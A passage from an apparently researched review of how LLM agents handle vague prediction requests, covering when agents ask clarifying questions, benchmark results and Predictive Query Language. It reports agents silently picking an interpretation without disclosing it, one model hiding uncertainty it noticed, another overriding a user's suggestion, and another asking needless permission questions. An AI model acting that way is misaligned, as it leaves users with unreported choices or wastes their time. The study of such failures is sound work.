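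The form of the training examples affected the model's score. On DiscoveryBench, a benchmark of research questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 14.64% before this training, 15.00% after training on all 5,613 examples, and 23.85% after training on only the 1,034 shortest exchanges. Training on ready-made tasks may therefore affect how agents behave, but Zhu and colleagues never varied whether an example supplied the task.

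Of 354 wrong responses sorted by cause, only a small share came from faulty code. Most came from failures of reasoning, such as forming a wrong hypothesis or stopping too early. A version of the model specialised for code did slightly worse than the general version, scoring 13.60% on DiscoveryBench and 36.50% on a set of statistical questions where the general version scored 39.71%. So extra training on code didn't improve the rest of the analysis. TopBench's table-specialist models also did far worse than the general ones, but they were older and smaller, so the gap may not be due to their specialisation.

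After fine-tuning on the 2,000 DSGym examples, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 2.9% to 33.07% on a set of hard financial questions. Nie and colleagues also tested their model only on specified tasks, so we don't know whether the training made it more or less likely to question a vague one.

Other evidence suggests that models can learn to formulate an analysis. In the comparison of models with human statisticians, fine-tuned open models outperformed GPT-4o at choosing columns and methods. This shows that fine-tuning helps, but not that a lack of such training caused the original failures, which may have had another cause.

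Gu and colleagues offer a version of the training explanation based on BLADE. They compared each model's results with its score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. Models with higher HumanEval scores generally did better on BLADE too, but the link was weaker for coverage than for precision. They suggest that current training favours getting one solution right over producing several, but they did not test this. The comparison also counts against the strongest form of the explanation, that training for execution teaches models nothing about setting up an analysis. If that were true, we might not expect models that are better at programming to be better at setting up analyses, though larger models may be better at both.

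Zhang and Coston's results raise a similar doubt. Even without a hint, the newer models chose the intended target for the employment data far more often than the older ones. Something in their development improved this choice, even though the standard benchmarks still supply the target. The cause may have been general reasoning ability or training on less tidy tasks, but outsiders can't tell which.

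Researchers could probably test the training explanation directly. They could train one copy of a model on complete task statements and another on the same tasks with some targets and metrics removed, rewarding the second copy for working out what it could and asking about the rest. Both copies would then attempt new requests under identical instructions. If training explains the difficulty, the second copy should ask more often about unclear tasks without asking needlessly about clear ones. Stoisser and colleagues recommend training agents to judge when to ask, but they did not train any.

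### Other explanations

Agents make some wrong choices because they lack information, whatever their training. In Ambig-DS, no amount of practice would reveal whether val_1 or val_2 was the real target, and agents did better once they could ask. But missing information doesn't explain why an agent didn't say it had made a choice. It also doesn't explain the wrong choices in Zhang and Coston's child-welfare task, where the stated purpose and the column descriptions gave the models enough information to see the problem.

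Agents may also be bad at detecting their own uncertainty. Stoisser and colleagues favour this explanation because neither of their two prompts produced reliable judgement about when to ask. But Gemini 3 Flash often noted in its reasoning that the target was unclear and did not raise this with the user, so much of the problem for that model, at least, was failing to act on uncertainty it had detected.

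An agent's instructions can also give it good reason to choose an interpretation and continue, whatever it learned in training. MLE-bench's prompt warns that an attempt fails without an answer file. It offers a tool for checking the file's format, but the agent has nobody to consult about the task. AIDE, one of the programs that Chan and colleagues used to run the agents, keeps prompting the model to improve its score, for up to 24 hours.

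Instructions and software affect how often agents ask clarifying questions. In AM-Bench, the rate depended more on the program that ran the agent than on the model. In Ambig-DS, GPT-5.4 went from always asking about a missing metric to never asking when the prompt discouraged unnecessary questions. Its training was the same in both cases, so training alone can't explain why it stopped asking.

These explanations are compatible with the one based on training. Practice on complete tasks could cause an agent to miss uncertainty, or to treat a mild warning about unnecessary questions as a ban. Changing the instructions might get the shop owner's agent to ask what "worry" means, but permission to ask won't be enough if the agent never notices that the word has several meanings.

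## Asking the user before modelling

An agent that notices two readings of "worry" can ask the shop owner which one is right. It can also pick one, either stating the choice in its report or saying nothing, which is silent misframing if the pick is wrong. The Ambig-DS rule is to ask whenever more than one reasonable framing remains. This leaves out the drawbacks of each option, which a more useful rule has to include.

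### When a question is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that the agent's favourite framing is right, *L* the cost of working from a wrong one, and *c* the cost of a question. An agent that commits expects to lose (1 − *p*) × *L*. If it asks, and the answer settles the matter, it loses only *c*. So it should ask when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*,

or in words, when the chance of a wrong framing times its cost exceeds the cost of the question.

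Suppose the agent assigns a 60% chance that the owner means customers who will stop ordering and a 40% chance that the owner means customers who will halve their spending. A list built on the wrong target would waste ten hours of phone calls. Asking the owner takes one hour, including the interruption and the wait. Choosing the likelier target without asking wastes 0.4 × 10 = 4 hours on average, so asking saves three hours. If *p* is the agent's confidence in the likelier target, the two options break even when (1 − *p*) × 10 = 1, or at 90% confidence.

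That threshold depends on the stakes. If the owner were only going to email vouchers, and a wrong list wasted two hours, the break-even point would be 50%, so the agent should go ahead at 60%.

Stating the assumption falls between the other two options. Suppose the owner takes six minutes to read the note and catches half of the wrong assumptions before phoning anyone. The table shows the expected loss in hours, excluding the agent's time.

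| Confidence in the likelier target | Commit silently | State the assumption | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 85% | 1.5 | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.0 |

With these numbers, the agent should ask below 82% confidence, state its assumption between 82% and 98%, and stay silent above 98%. But these thresholds depend heavily on how often the owner catches a mistake. If the owner catches one mistake in ten, asking is better up to 90% confidence. The experts usually sided with Claude Code, which suggests that people may not challenge a stated assumption very often.

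*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) gives the general form of the rule, which comes from decision theory. The agent works out the expected value of its best action now, then the expected value of its best action after each possible answer, weighted by how likely that answer is. The question is worth the difference, and the agent asks only if that outweighs the burden of asking. The simple rule is the case where the answer removes all doubt. The general rule also covers questions whose answers wouldn't change what the agent does. If both targets put the same twenty customers at the top of the list, and the owner will phone only twenty, asking which target the owner meant is worth nothing, even if the two are equally likely.

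Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash apply this rule to guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings. The alternatives included asking whenever confidence fell below a fixed threshold, which doesn't account for a wrong diagnosis mattering more than a wrong guess at an animal.

The weak point is that the agent has to estimate *p*. An agent that is 95% sure of its guess but right only 60% of the time will commit to it when it should ask the user.

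### A test of finding out what the user means

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can work out a hidden task by talking to the user. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a mathematical model of someone who acts step by step without seeing everything that matters. In this one, the situation at each turn has three parts: the true task, which never changes; the user's current intent, meaning how much of the task the user has worked out or revealed; and the conversation so far. The assistant sees only the conversation. At each turn it writes a message and decides whether to commit, which ends the conversation.

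A language model plays the user and describes the task vaguely at first, then more specifically as the conversation continues. In one case, "I need something to keep him busy" turns out to mean a toy excavator. After each turn, the researchers ask the assistant to rank 15 candidate tasks, one of which is right. They do this in a separate thread so that the candidates don't give the assistant hints in the main conversation. The assistant succeeds if it ranks the right task first when it commits, which would happen 6.7% of the time by chance.

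Nobody carries out the task, so the score measures interpretation alone, unlike an end-to-end score. The domains were shopping, professional work (such as drafting a letter of intent to buy a building) and command-line jobs. None was predictive modelling. The table shows how often models found the right task from the vaguest requests.

| | Shopping | Professional work | Command-line jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
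| Average of 14 models | 22.0% | 27.6% | 32.2% |
| Best model | 53.9% (Qwen3.5-35B) | 40.0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 61.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 22.1% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.8% | 25.3% | 25.0% |

All 14 models scored between 81 and 88 out of 100 at ranking products when requests were complete, so the shopping scores don't reflect a lack of that skill.

GPT-5.4 committed to a task after one to two and a half turns on average in every domain. That seems hasty given the study's reward, which gives up to 1.5 points depending on how high the right task is ranked and deducts 0.02 per turn. A question makes up for its deduction if it moves the right task up by a fifth of a place. But longer conversations didn't guarantee success. Qwen3.5-9B took six to nine turns and found the right task about as often as GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also isn't always hasty, as it talked for about ten turns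 in a separate comparison with more concrete shopping requests.

Dai and colleagues also put 50 people in the assistant's role, and they found the right product 48% of the time. The people got concrete requests for just five products, so that figure isn't comparable with the averages above. On the same requests, the best model, GLM-5.1, scored 36.9% and the median model about 25%. People did much better than any model when the product was an antacid, but worse than most models when it was dog treats.

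People scored 0.64 on the study's own reward, below even the worst model's 0.70. The deductions for taking turns would be too small to explain this gap, even if everyone had used all 15. So when people missed the right product, they must often have ranked it low, perhaps because they had picked a favourite and didn't bother to order the rest.

When Dai and colleagues gave the models transcripts of the human assistants' conversations, the median model's success rate rose from 25% to 49.5%. The models evidently had trouble conducting a good conversation with the user, even though they could draw the right conclusion from one.

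Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on vague shopping requests from 15.2% to 23.6%. The share of conversations that ended with the model confidently wrong fell from 53.0% to 18.8%. For an agent that follows the ask-or-commit rule, that drop may matter more than the higher score, because false confidence stops the agent from asking. But on the concrete requests that people had also tried, the trained model scored 27.5% and the untrained one 26.6%, so the improvement may not carry over even to other shopping requests.

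These results probably understate what current models can do. Dai and colleagues switched reasoning off or set it to the lowest level, and the models they tested are older than GPT-6 Astra and its rivals.

### What answers are worth during a long job

In the POMDP study, asking a question added one turn for the assistant. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, look at jobs that take dozens of steps, where a question interrupts someone who has moved on to other work. They start with a complete task and have a language model split its instructions into separate pieces of information. They then remove one or two pieces and run agents on what is left. If the agents always fail, the missing information was critical. If they sometimes succeed, they could partly fill the gap themselves, and if they always succeed, they could fill it completely.

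The benchmark has 285 of these incomplete tasks, drawn from three existing sets. The missing information may be about the goal, a constraint, an input or the context. For example, "List top customers" lacks a constraint because it doesn't define "top".

The table gives results for the 100 tasks that involve a range of software tools. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. The first column is high because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that leading models could solve.

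| Model | Complete instructions | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Asking the user recovered about half of the loss, or a little more. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions. On the code-repair tasks, Sonnet asked in 11% of runs and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and gained 22 points.

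Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 about the user. The gain is in the partial-progress score, which was 39.3 without questions.

| What the agent heard about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy; interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
| Doing other work but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

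The differences between rows give a rough value for the extra questions. The agent asked 62 more questions by default than with the "very busy" user, and these added 6.6 points, or about 0.11 each. The next 80 added 2.3 points, or 0.03 each. So the default was a reasonable place to stop unless answering questions took the user almost no effort, and telling the agent that the user was busy cut questions that were worth almost as much as the ones it kept. The "very busy" instruction also told the agent to make reasonable assumptions about minor details, but not to report them, so the experiment doesn't show how much stating those assumptions would have helped.

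LHAW has two limits that matter for prediction. Pu and colleagues deliberately left out requests with several valid readings, and they discarded any edit that turned the task into a different one that an agent could complete. The owner's question is the kind of request they excluded. Also, the answer to every useful question in LHAW was text that someone had removed, whereas the owner has never written down what "worry" means.

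One side result does apply to vague wording such as "worry". Agents could do worse when a vague phrase replaced a detail than when the detail was missing, because they often made a confident wrong assumption about the phrase, whereas a gap might have prompted them to ask.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, used some of the same tasks to test when an answer has to arrive. They removed a detail from the instructions and supplied it at a fixed point in the job. On the software-tool tasks, agents succeeded 40% of the time without the goal and 80% of the time with complete instructions. When the goal arrived a tenth of the way through, they succeeded 78% of the time. At three tenths the figure was 50%, and by seven tenths the answer no longer helped. The value of supplying a missing input, such as which file to use, declined more slowly.

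The target is the goal of a prediction task, so this supports asking about it before modelling. But a tenth of the way through these short jobs was only one or two actions. The shop's agent would need a few more to find out that customers typically order every seven weeks, and a question that mentions this is easier to answer. The delay should do little harm, because looking at tables doesn't commit the agent to anything.

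On their own, the models didn't ask that early. In 300 sessions of simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### Instructions that arrive over several rounds

Data analysts often leave decisions until they have seen a first result. *IDA-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has 25 predictive-modelling tasks designed around this habit and built from recent Kaggle notebooks. A language model plays an analyst who knows the goal, the metric and about eight facts or preferences per task, such as, in one task, that a blank in a spending column means the person spent nothing. The simulated analyst starts with general instructions and gives details only when the agent asks for guidance or does something that contradicts them. An agent succeeds if its predictions are at least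 as good as the original notebook's.

The best three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each succeeded on 40% of tasks. Claude averaged about five exchanges with the user and tended to push ahead, in one case dismissing the user's suggestion and submitting an earlier model. Gemini averaged 18 exchanges and kept asking for approval, sometimes until it hit the limit of 30. Li and colleagues call Claude's style "overconfident" and Gemini's "cautious". Gemini was cautious partly because the instructions required explicit confirmation before any consequential change to the data.

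In many of its questions, Gemini asked for permission to carry out a plan it had already described. Answering such a question takes the user as much effort as answering any other, but rarely adds new information. It would be more useful to ask what a blank in the data means, because the answer could change the model.

Li and colleagues also tried a user who volunteered precise instructions, a few at a time. DeepSeek-V3's success rate rose from 24% to about 40%, although it produced fewer valid answer files. Missing information therefore explained part of its failures, but it still failed most tasks when given nearly all the details. All of these models date from early 2025. The user's script also included the target and the metric, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can help someone who lacks them.

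### Busy users and questions they can't answer

Asking takes up the user's time. The rule already accounts for this with *c*, but *c* isn't fixed. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model one person who oversees several agents, so each question also delays the answers the other agents are waiting for. Their agents can search old records before asking. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the owner once defined "lost customer" in an email, and that each search has a 50% chance of finding the email if it exists. The first search has a 25% chance of success. After two failures, the email probably doesn't exist, so the next search has only a 10% chance of success and the agent may as well ask.

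An agent can also keep working while it waits for an answer. For example, it can connect Ruth's guest orders to her account, which it will have to do whatever the owner means by "worry". In the model, having other work can make it better for the agent to ask sooner, because it loses less time by waiting. In simulations, a policy that took account of all the waiting agents cut total costs by 18–31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

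A more serious objection is that the user may not know the answer. If the user can give a useful answer with probability *r*, and the agent otherwise learns nothing, the agent should ask when *r* × (1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*. In the 60–40 example, *r* must exceed 25%. At *r* = 50%, the break-even confidence falls from 90% to 80%.

The agent can raise *r* by wording its questions carefully. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of questions in software engineering, notes that a general request for more details is easy to answer but tells the agent little, while a very technical question may ask for something important that the user can't supply. The shop owner couldn't say how much time to leave between the anchor time and the prediction window, but could probably say how much warning they need before a customer leaves. An owner with no opinion about targets may still know whether they're worried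 about Karim.

### Real users and simulated ones

In nearly all of these experiments, a language model played the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. People wrote short messages in 29% of turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. They also left out details and complained when things went wrong, while the simulators tended to be polite and give full information at the start.

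Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found a smaller gap on 18 retail tasks. They chose the tasks so that agents would average 50% success with simulated users, and agents averaged 45.2% with American users. Agents did better with people than with simulators on the hardest tasks, but this is partly an artefact, because the hardest tasks were those where all five simulated runs had failed, and some of those failures will have been bad luck. Agents succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

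Dai and colleagues checked their simulator against real shoppers and found almost no difference, with success rates of 42.0% and 40.9%. The models scored higher when the simulator no longer revealed the shopper's intent gradually. But each real shopper had chosen a product from their own purchase history, so the check covers only people who already know what they want.

Asking would therefore probably help someone like the shop owner less than the measured gains suggest. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check whether the conclusions hold. For prediction, those people would need to bring a real decision of their own, because a participant who has read the right target in a briefing can always answer when asked about it.

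## Writing the task down in a checkable form

Suppose the agent asks what "worry" means and the owner replies, "The regulars who seem to be drifting away." The agent still has to turn that answer into a label for every customer. If it does so inside 200 lines of code, the owner will probably never see which label it chose. One proposed remedy is for the agent to write down the prediction task in a short form with fixed parts, so that a program or a person can check it before the agent trains a model.

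### From labelling functions to lists of tasks

Before LLM agents existed, Kanter and colleagues found that companies often understood their business problem but struggled to turn it into a specific prediction task. Data scientists usually received labels as a column of true and false values, with no record of where they came from. The researchers began to define such tasks in a structured way and called this *prediction engineering*.

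In this system, a person writes a *labelling function*, a short piece of code that takes the data, one entity and a point in time, and returns a label with a *cutoff time*. The cutoff time serves as the anchor time, because the software ignores inputs recorded after it. For the shop, the function might take Karim and 1 October 2025 and return "no", because he ordered again within 90 days. The person also sets the prediction window, the lead and the minimum gap between two examples of the same customer. The software then searches the whole history for training examples, and can repeat the search whenever the person changes the definition.

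Once a task is a combination of standard parts, a computer can also list the combinations. Xu, Karmaker Santu and Veeramachaneni (2019) did this in *MLFriend* for tables of dated events, such as flights. They point out that a goal like predicting flight delays could mean predicting whether a flight will be late or how many will be, for each flight number, aircraft or airline, over the next few hours or the next year, so one sentence can become tens of tasks. MLFriend builds each task from an entity, one filter and one aggregation. In the task of predicting how many delayed flights each airline will have tomorrow, the entity is the airline, the filter keeps only delayed flights, and the aggregation counts them.

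The number of possible tasks grows quickly with the number of columns. The flight table has 19 columns, which allow 35 filters and 48 aggregations, or 1,680 combinations for each type of entity. Even the shop's orders table, which has only a customer, a date and an amount, allows 15. MLFriend could keep all orders, those above some amount or those below it, and then count them or take their total, average, smallest or largest amount. None of the 15 is "spending falls by half", because that requires comparing spending before and after the anchor time, and MLFriend calculates each label only from records after it.

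### Why a list of tasks isn't enough

On three datasets, covering bike hire, flights and YouTube videos, MLFriend generated 2,885 candidate tasks with enough data to train on. Nine data scientists, two of whom did most of the work, removed the tasks they considered meaningless, which left 722. The paper's abstract reports that experts deemed these 722 useful, but that is a stronger claim than the test supports, because the annotators rated usefulness for a decision separately, and only when comparing the remaining tasks. Xu and colleagues had first tried crowd workers, who struggled to understand the tasks and gave random answers.

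About a quarter of the tasks made sense to an expert, but that doesn't help much with finding the one a particular user wants. An airline manager who wanted one of the 415 meaningful flight tasks would still have to reject the other 414. Which task is useful also depends on the user's purpose. Predicting the number of long-haul flights next year is useful to someone studying the growth of air travel, but not to someone studying delays.

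We can't choose a prediction task by accuracy either. When a model predicted a number almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9, the task tended to be trivial. Sheni, Schreck and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction Factory*, add that a company can't use accuracy to decide whether to predict which customers will never return or which will stop buying clothes. A company worried about churn might even do better to predict which product to recommend next.

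MLFriend narrows the list by showing ten tasks at a time and learning from the ones the user marks as good. Over ten rounds, it found two to three times as many top-rated tasks as random selection. But the user in this test was a simulation based on the annotators' general ranking, not someone with a decision to make. A list might still help the shop owner, who may recognise the right task without being able to describe it.

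### Predictive Query Language

Predictive Query Language (PQL) lets someone write down the one task they want. Kocijan and colleagues modelled it on SQL. This query expresses the reading of "worry" in which a customer places no order for 90 days:

```
PREDICT COUNT(orders.*, 0, 90, days) = 0
FOR EACH customers.customer_id
WHERE COUNT(orders.*, -90, 0, days) > 0
```

The PREDICT line defines the target by counting a customer's orders from day 0 to day 90 after the anchor time. The label is "yes" if there are none. FOR EACH names the entity, and WHERE keeps only customers who ordered in the 90 days before the anchor time. The researchers developed the language at Kumo, whose documentation uses the same pattern with 30-day windows to predict churn among active users.

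The software turns the query into a training table as follows:

1. It works out how much history each example covers. This query looks back 90 days and forward 90, so the answer is 180.
2. It picks anchor times in the past, usually 180 days apart so that examples don't overlap.
3. At each anchor time, it finds the customers who meet the WHERE condition.
4. It calculates each customer's label from the orders in the window, and adds a row with the customer, the anchor time and the label.

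Each row's anchor time also sets the cut-off for its inputs. To make new predictions, the software sets the anchor time to today and ignores the PREDICT line, since the labels aren't known yet.

The software derives the type of task from the target, so the query doesn't need to specify it. A comparison such as "= 0" means classification, a total means regression, and a list of the products a customer will buy means recommendation.

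### Two readings, line by line

The published grammar can't directly express the other reading, that a customer's spending will fall by half, because it can compare a quantity only with a constant, such as 0 or $100, not with the customer's earlier spending. Kocijan and colleagues plan to remove this limit. For now, the closest query predicts how much each customer will spend, and the agent must then compare the forecast with past spending. The table shows both queries and the labels they would give the four invented customers on 1 October 2025, if the software treats no orders as $0.

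| | Will stop ordering | Will spend half as much |
|---|---|---|
| PREDICT | `COUNT(orders.*, 0, 90, days) = 0` | `SUM(orders.amount, 0, 90, days)` |
| FOR EACH | `customers.customer_id` | `customers.customer_id` |
| WHERE | `COUNT(orders.*, -90, 0, days) > 0` | `SUM(orders.amount, -90, 0, days) > 0` |
| Derived type | classification | regression |
| Ruth | no | $95 |
| Karim | no | $65 |
| Joan | yes | $0 |
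| Pete | not in the table | not in the table |

The last two lines of each query select the same customers, so the queries differ only in the first line. That difference would be much harder to find in two long programs. The queries also show smaller choices that the owner might dispute. The WHERE line excludes Pete, and deleting it would include him again. The window starts at 0, which gives the owner no warning time, but changing "0, 90" to "14, 104" would give two weeks.

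The second query leaves an important step unchecked. Karim's $65 is worrying only compared with the $270 he spent before, and the agent makes that comparison outside the query. The agent could instead express the drop in the query language using fixed amounts, by selecting customers who spent over $200 in the last 90 days and predicting whether they will spend under $100 in the next 90. That query is valid and catches Karim, but it excludes Joan, whose spending fell from $60 to nothing.

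### What the software can check

The software can check a query against the database's structure before training. The language requires exactly one label for each pair of entity and anchor time, and a time window that the software can read from the query. It also filters inputs by date, which should prevent much of the leakage that agents introduce when they write their own code.

This protection depends on the dates in the database being right, so it wouldn't catch the shop's "total spent" column, whose changes have no dates. Kocijan and colleagues report that some real databases have records with missing dates or undated changes, which need manual cleaning first.

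A query can also pass every check and produce unsuitable training data. If the agent runs the first query on 1 October 2026, the latest anchor time with a complete 90-day window is 3 July. Moving back 180 days at a time gives 4 January 2026, 8 July 2025 and 9 January 2025. None of those windows includes November or December, so the model would learn nothing about how customers behave before the holidays. The query itself is correct. The software could avoid the problem by choosing different anchor times, but it has no information indicating that the season matters.

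The published grammar has no clause for the evaluation objective. Kumo's documentation describes an EVALUATE command, which in its example returns three standard measures of numerical error. An owner who can phone only twenty people would need a different measure. Kanter and colleagues' earlier system let users define such a measure by writing a function that calculated what the model's mistakes would cost them.

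Above all, the software can't check whether the target is the one the user needs. In the Ambig-DS tasks, a query that predicted val_1 would be as valid as one that predicted val_2. The software also can't check whether a query accounts for past decisions that changed the recorded outcomes. PQL has an ASSUMING clause that restricts training to examples where some later event did or didn't happen. If the owner had phoned customers in the first week of October and logged the calls, adding `ASSUMING COUNT(calls.*, 0, 7, days) = 0` would train the model only on customers nobody had phoned. But the query is also valid without that line, so the agent has to know to add it.

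Even the language's designers overlook a complication when they suggest estimating a notification's effect by comparing predictions from a query that assumes one with those from a query that makes no assumption. The model for the second query learns from both customers who got a notification and customers who didn't. If 60% got one, and the two groups were otherwise alike, the comparison would show only 40% of the effect.

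### Whether a person would catch the rest

Someone therefore has to read the specification and decide whether it fits the purpose. Hassan, Knipper and Karmaker Santu (2023), in *ChatGPT as your Personal Data Scientist*, built a system around this step. ChatGPT asks questions, fills in a structured form one entry at a time, then describes the completed form in plain English for the user to approve. The paper gives examples but no measured results, and two examples show how approval can fail.

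In the first, the form is for classifying the severity of flight delays, but the description is of a forecast of total delay over the next month, and it adds a restriction to one airline. The description was part of a sample answer in the prompt, meant to show ChatGPT how to describe a form. Anyone who approved the description would have approved a different task from the one the system was about to run.

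In the second example, the aim is to help students at risk of failing, but the data include only students with attendance above 75% and more than a minimum amount of study, which probably excludes many of those most at risk. The simulated conversation ends with the user replying, "That seems all right to me."

A program can prevent the first failure by using fixed rules to generate the English from the form. In Prediction Factory, the sentence is the specification, and users set the parts that vary with drop-down menus. In a trial of that system, 22 data scientists wrote 94 reports on models of online grocery shoppers, and 26 experts chose which to fund. Reports from the most automated version won 57.5% of direct comparisons against those from the least automated version. But both versions built training examples automatically from the user's task, so the result doesn't show whether a structured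 specification helped. The experts also saw the reports only after the models had been trained.

The second failure is harder to prevent, because the user can understand every word and still miss what the filter does. Showing examples as well as a description might help. A query runs on past data, so the agent can look up the labels of customers the user knows before it trains anything. An owner who couldn't read PQL could still see that the first query marks Karim as "no", and could object. None of these papers tested that kind of check.

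### How well models write specifications

There is little direct evidence on whether LLMs can turn ordinary requests into the right predictive query, and no published test seems to measure how often an agent's query matches the task its user had in mind. Kocijan and colleagues measured how fast their software builds training tables, not who writes the queries or how well. *KumoRFM-2* (2026), which describes a prediction model that answers PQL queries, presents PQL as a link between plain-language requests and the model, so that agents don't have to assemble the model's inputs themselves. Kumo also offers instructions for coding agents on using its software, and describes PQL as one of the "guardrails".

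The closest results come from simpler forms. In *Introducing "Forecast Utterance" for Conversational Data Science*, Hassan, Knipper and Karmaker Santu (2023) collected 723 requests about three datasets and tried to extract each request's target column, aggregation, filter column and filter condition. Their form had no place for the entity or the prediction window, so it could not record "for each airline" and "next week" in one of their examples.

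The experiments used small language models that predate ChatGPT. The best F1 scores for finding the right phrases were 0.90 on flights, 0.80 on food delivery and 0.64 on student performance. Filter conditions were the hardest part, especially when a request only implied them. People with data-science experience wrote the requests, so the shop owner's request would probably be harder.

Hassan and colleagues also report that ChatGPT struggled with filter conditions, but the conversation they show is weak evidence of this. The request was about students who had taken part in extra-curricular activities, and ChatGPT proposed the condition that the activities column equals "Yes". That looks right, but the user kept rejecting it without giving an alternative, and the final specification had no filter condition.

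In *AutoMMLab* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), models converted 80 requests for image-recognition systems into structured forms. GPT-4 filled in 96.5% of the fields correctly but got every field right in only 80% of requests. A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the job, got 98.2% of fields and 86.25% of whole requests right. The whole-request figure matters more for a prediction task, because a single wrong field can produce the wrong model. Computer-vision researchers wrote these requests, so the requests are likely to be clearer than the owner's.

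*Large Language Models for Automated Cross-Domain Machine Learning Task Type Identification* (Tsialis, Limmer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify one part of the specification, the type of task, from a dataset and its target column. On ordinary tables, the best model had an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0.93 for AutoGluon, a tool that automates model building. When the test also included data recorded over time, the best score was 0.90, and models small enough for a consumer graphics card reached 0.75.

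But the user had to supply the target, which Tsialis and colleagues say "cannot easily be inferred automatically". In PQL, fixed rules determine the type of task from the target, so a model that does well on this test has done what the language already does. Zhang and Coston's results suggest a similar division, since models almost always wrote suitable code once the prompt gave them the target and the training procedure.

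A better test would start with people who have a decision to make but haven't settled on a target. An agent would write a query from each person's request, and the person would revise it after seeing how it labelled cases they knew. Researchers could compare the labels from the original and revised queries instead of the wording. For the shop, "no orders in 90 days" and "no spending in 90 days" would count as the same task, while a change to Karim's label would show that the agent had picked the wrong task.
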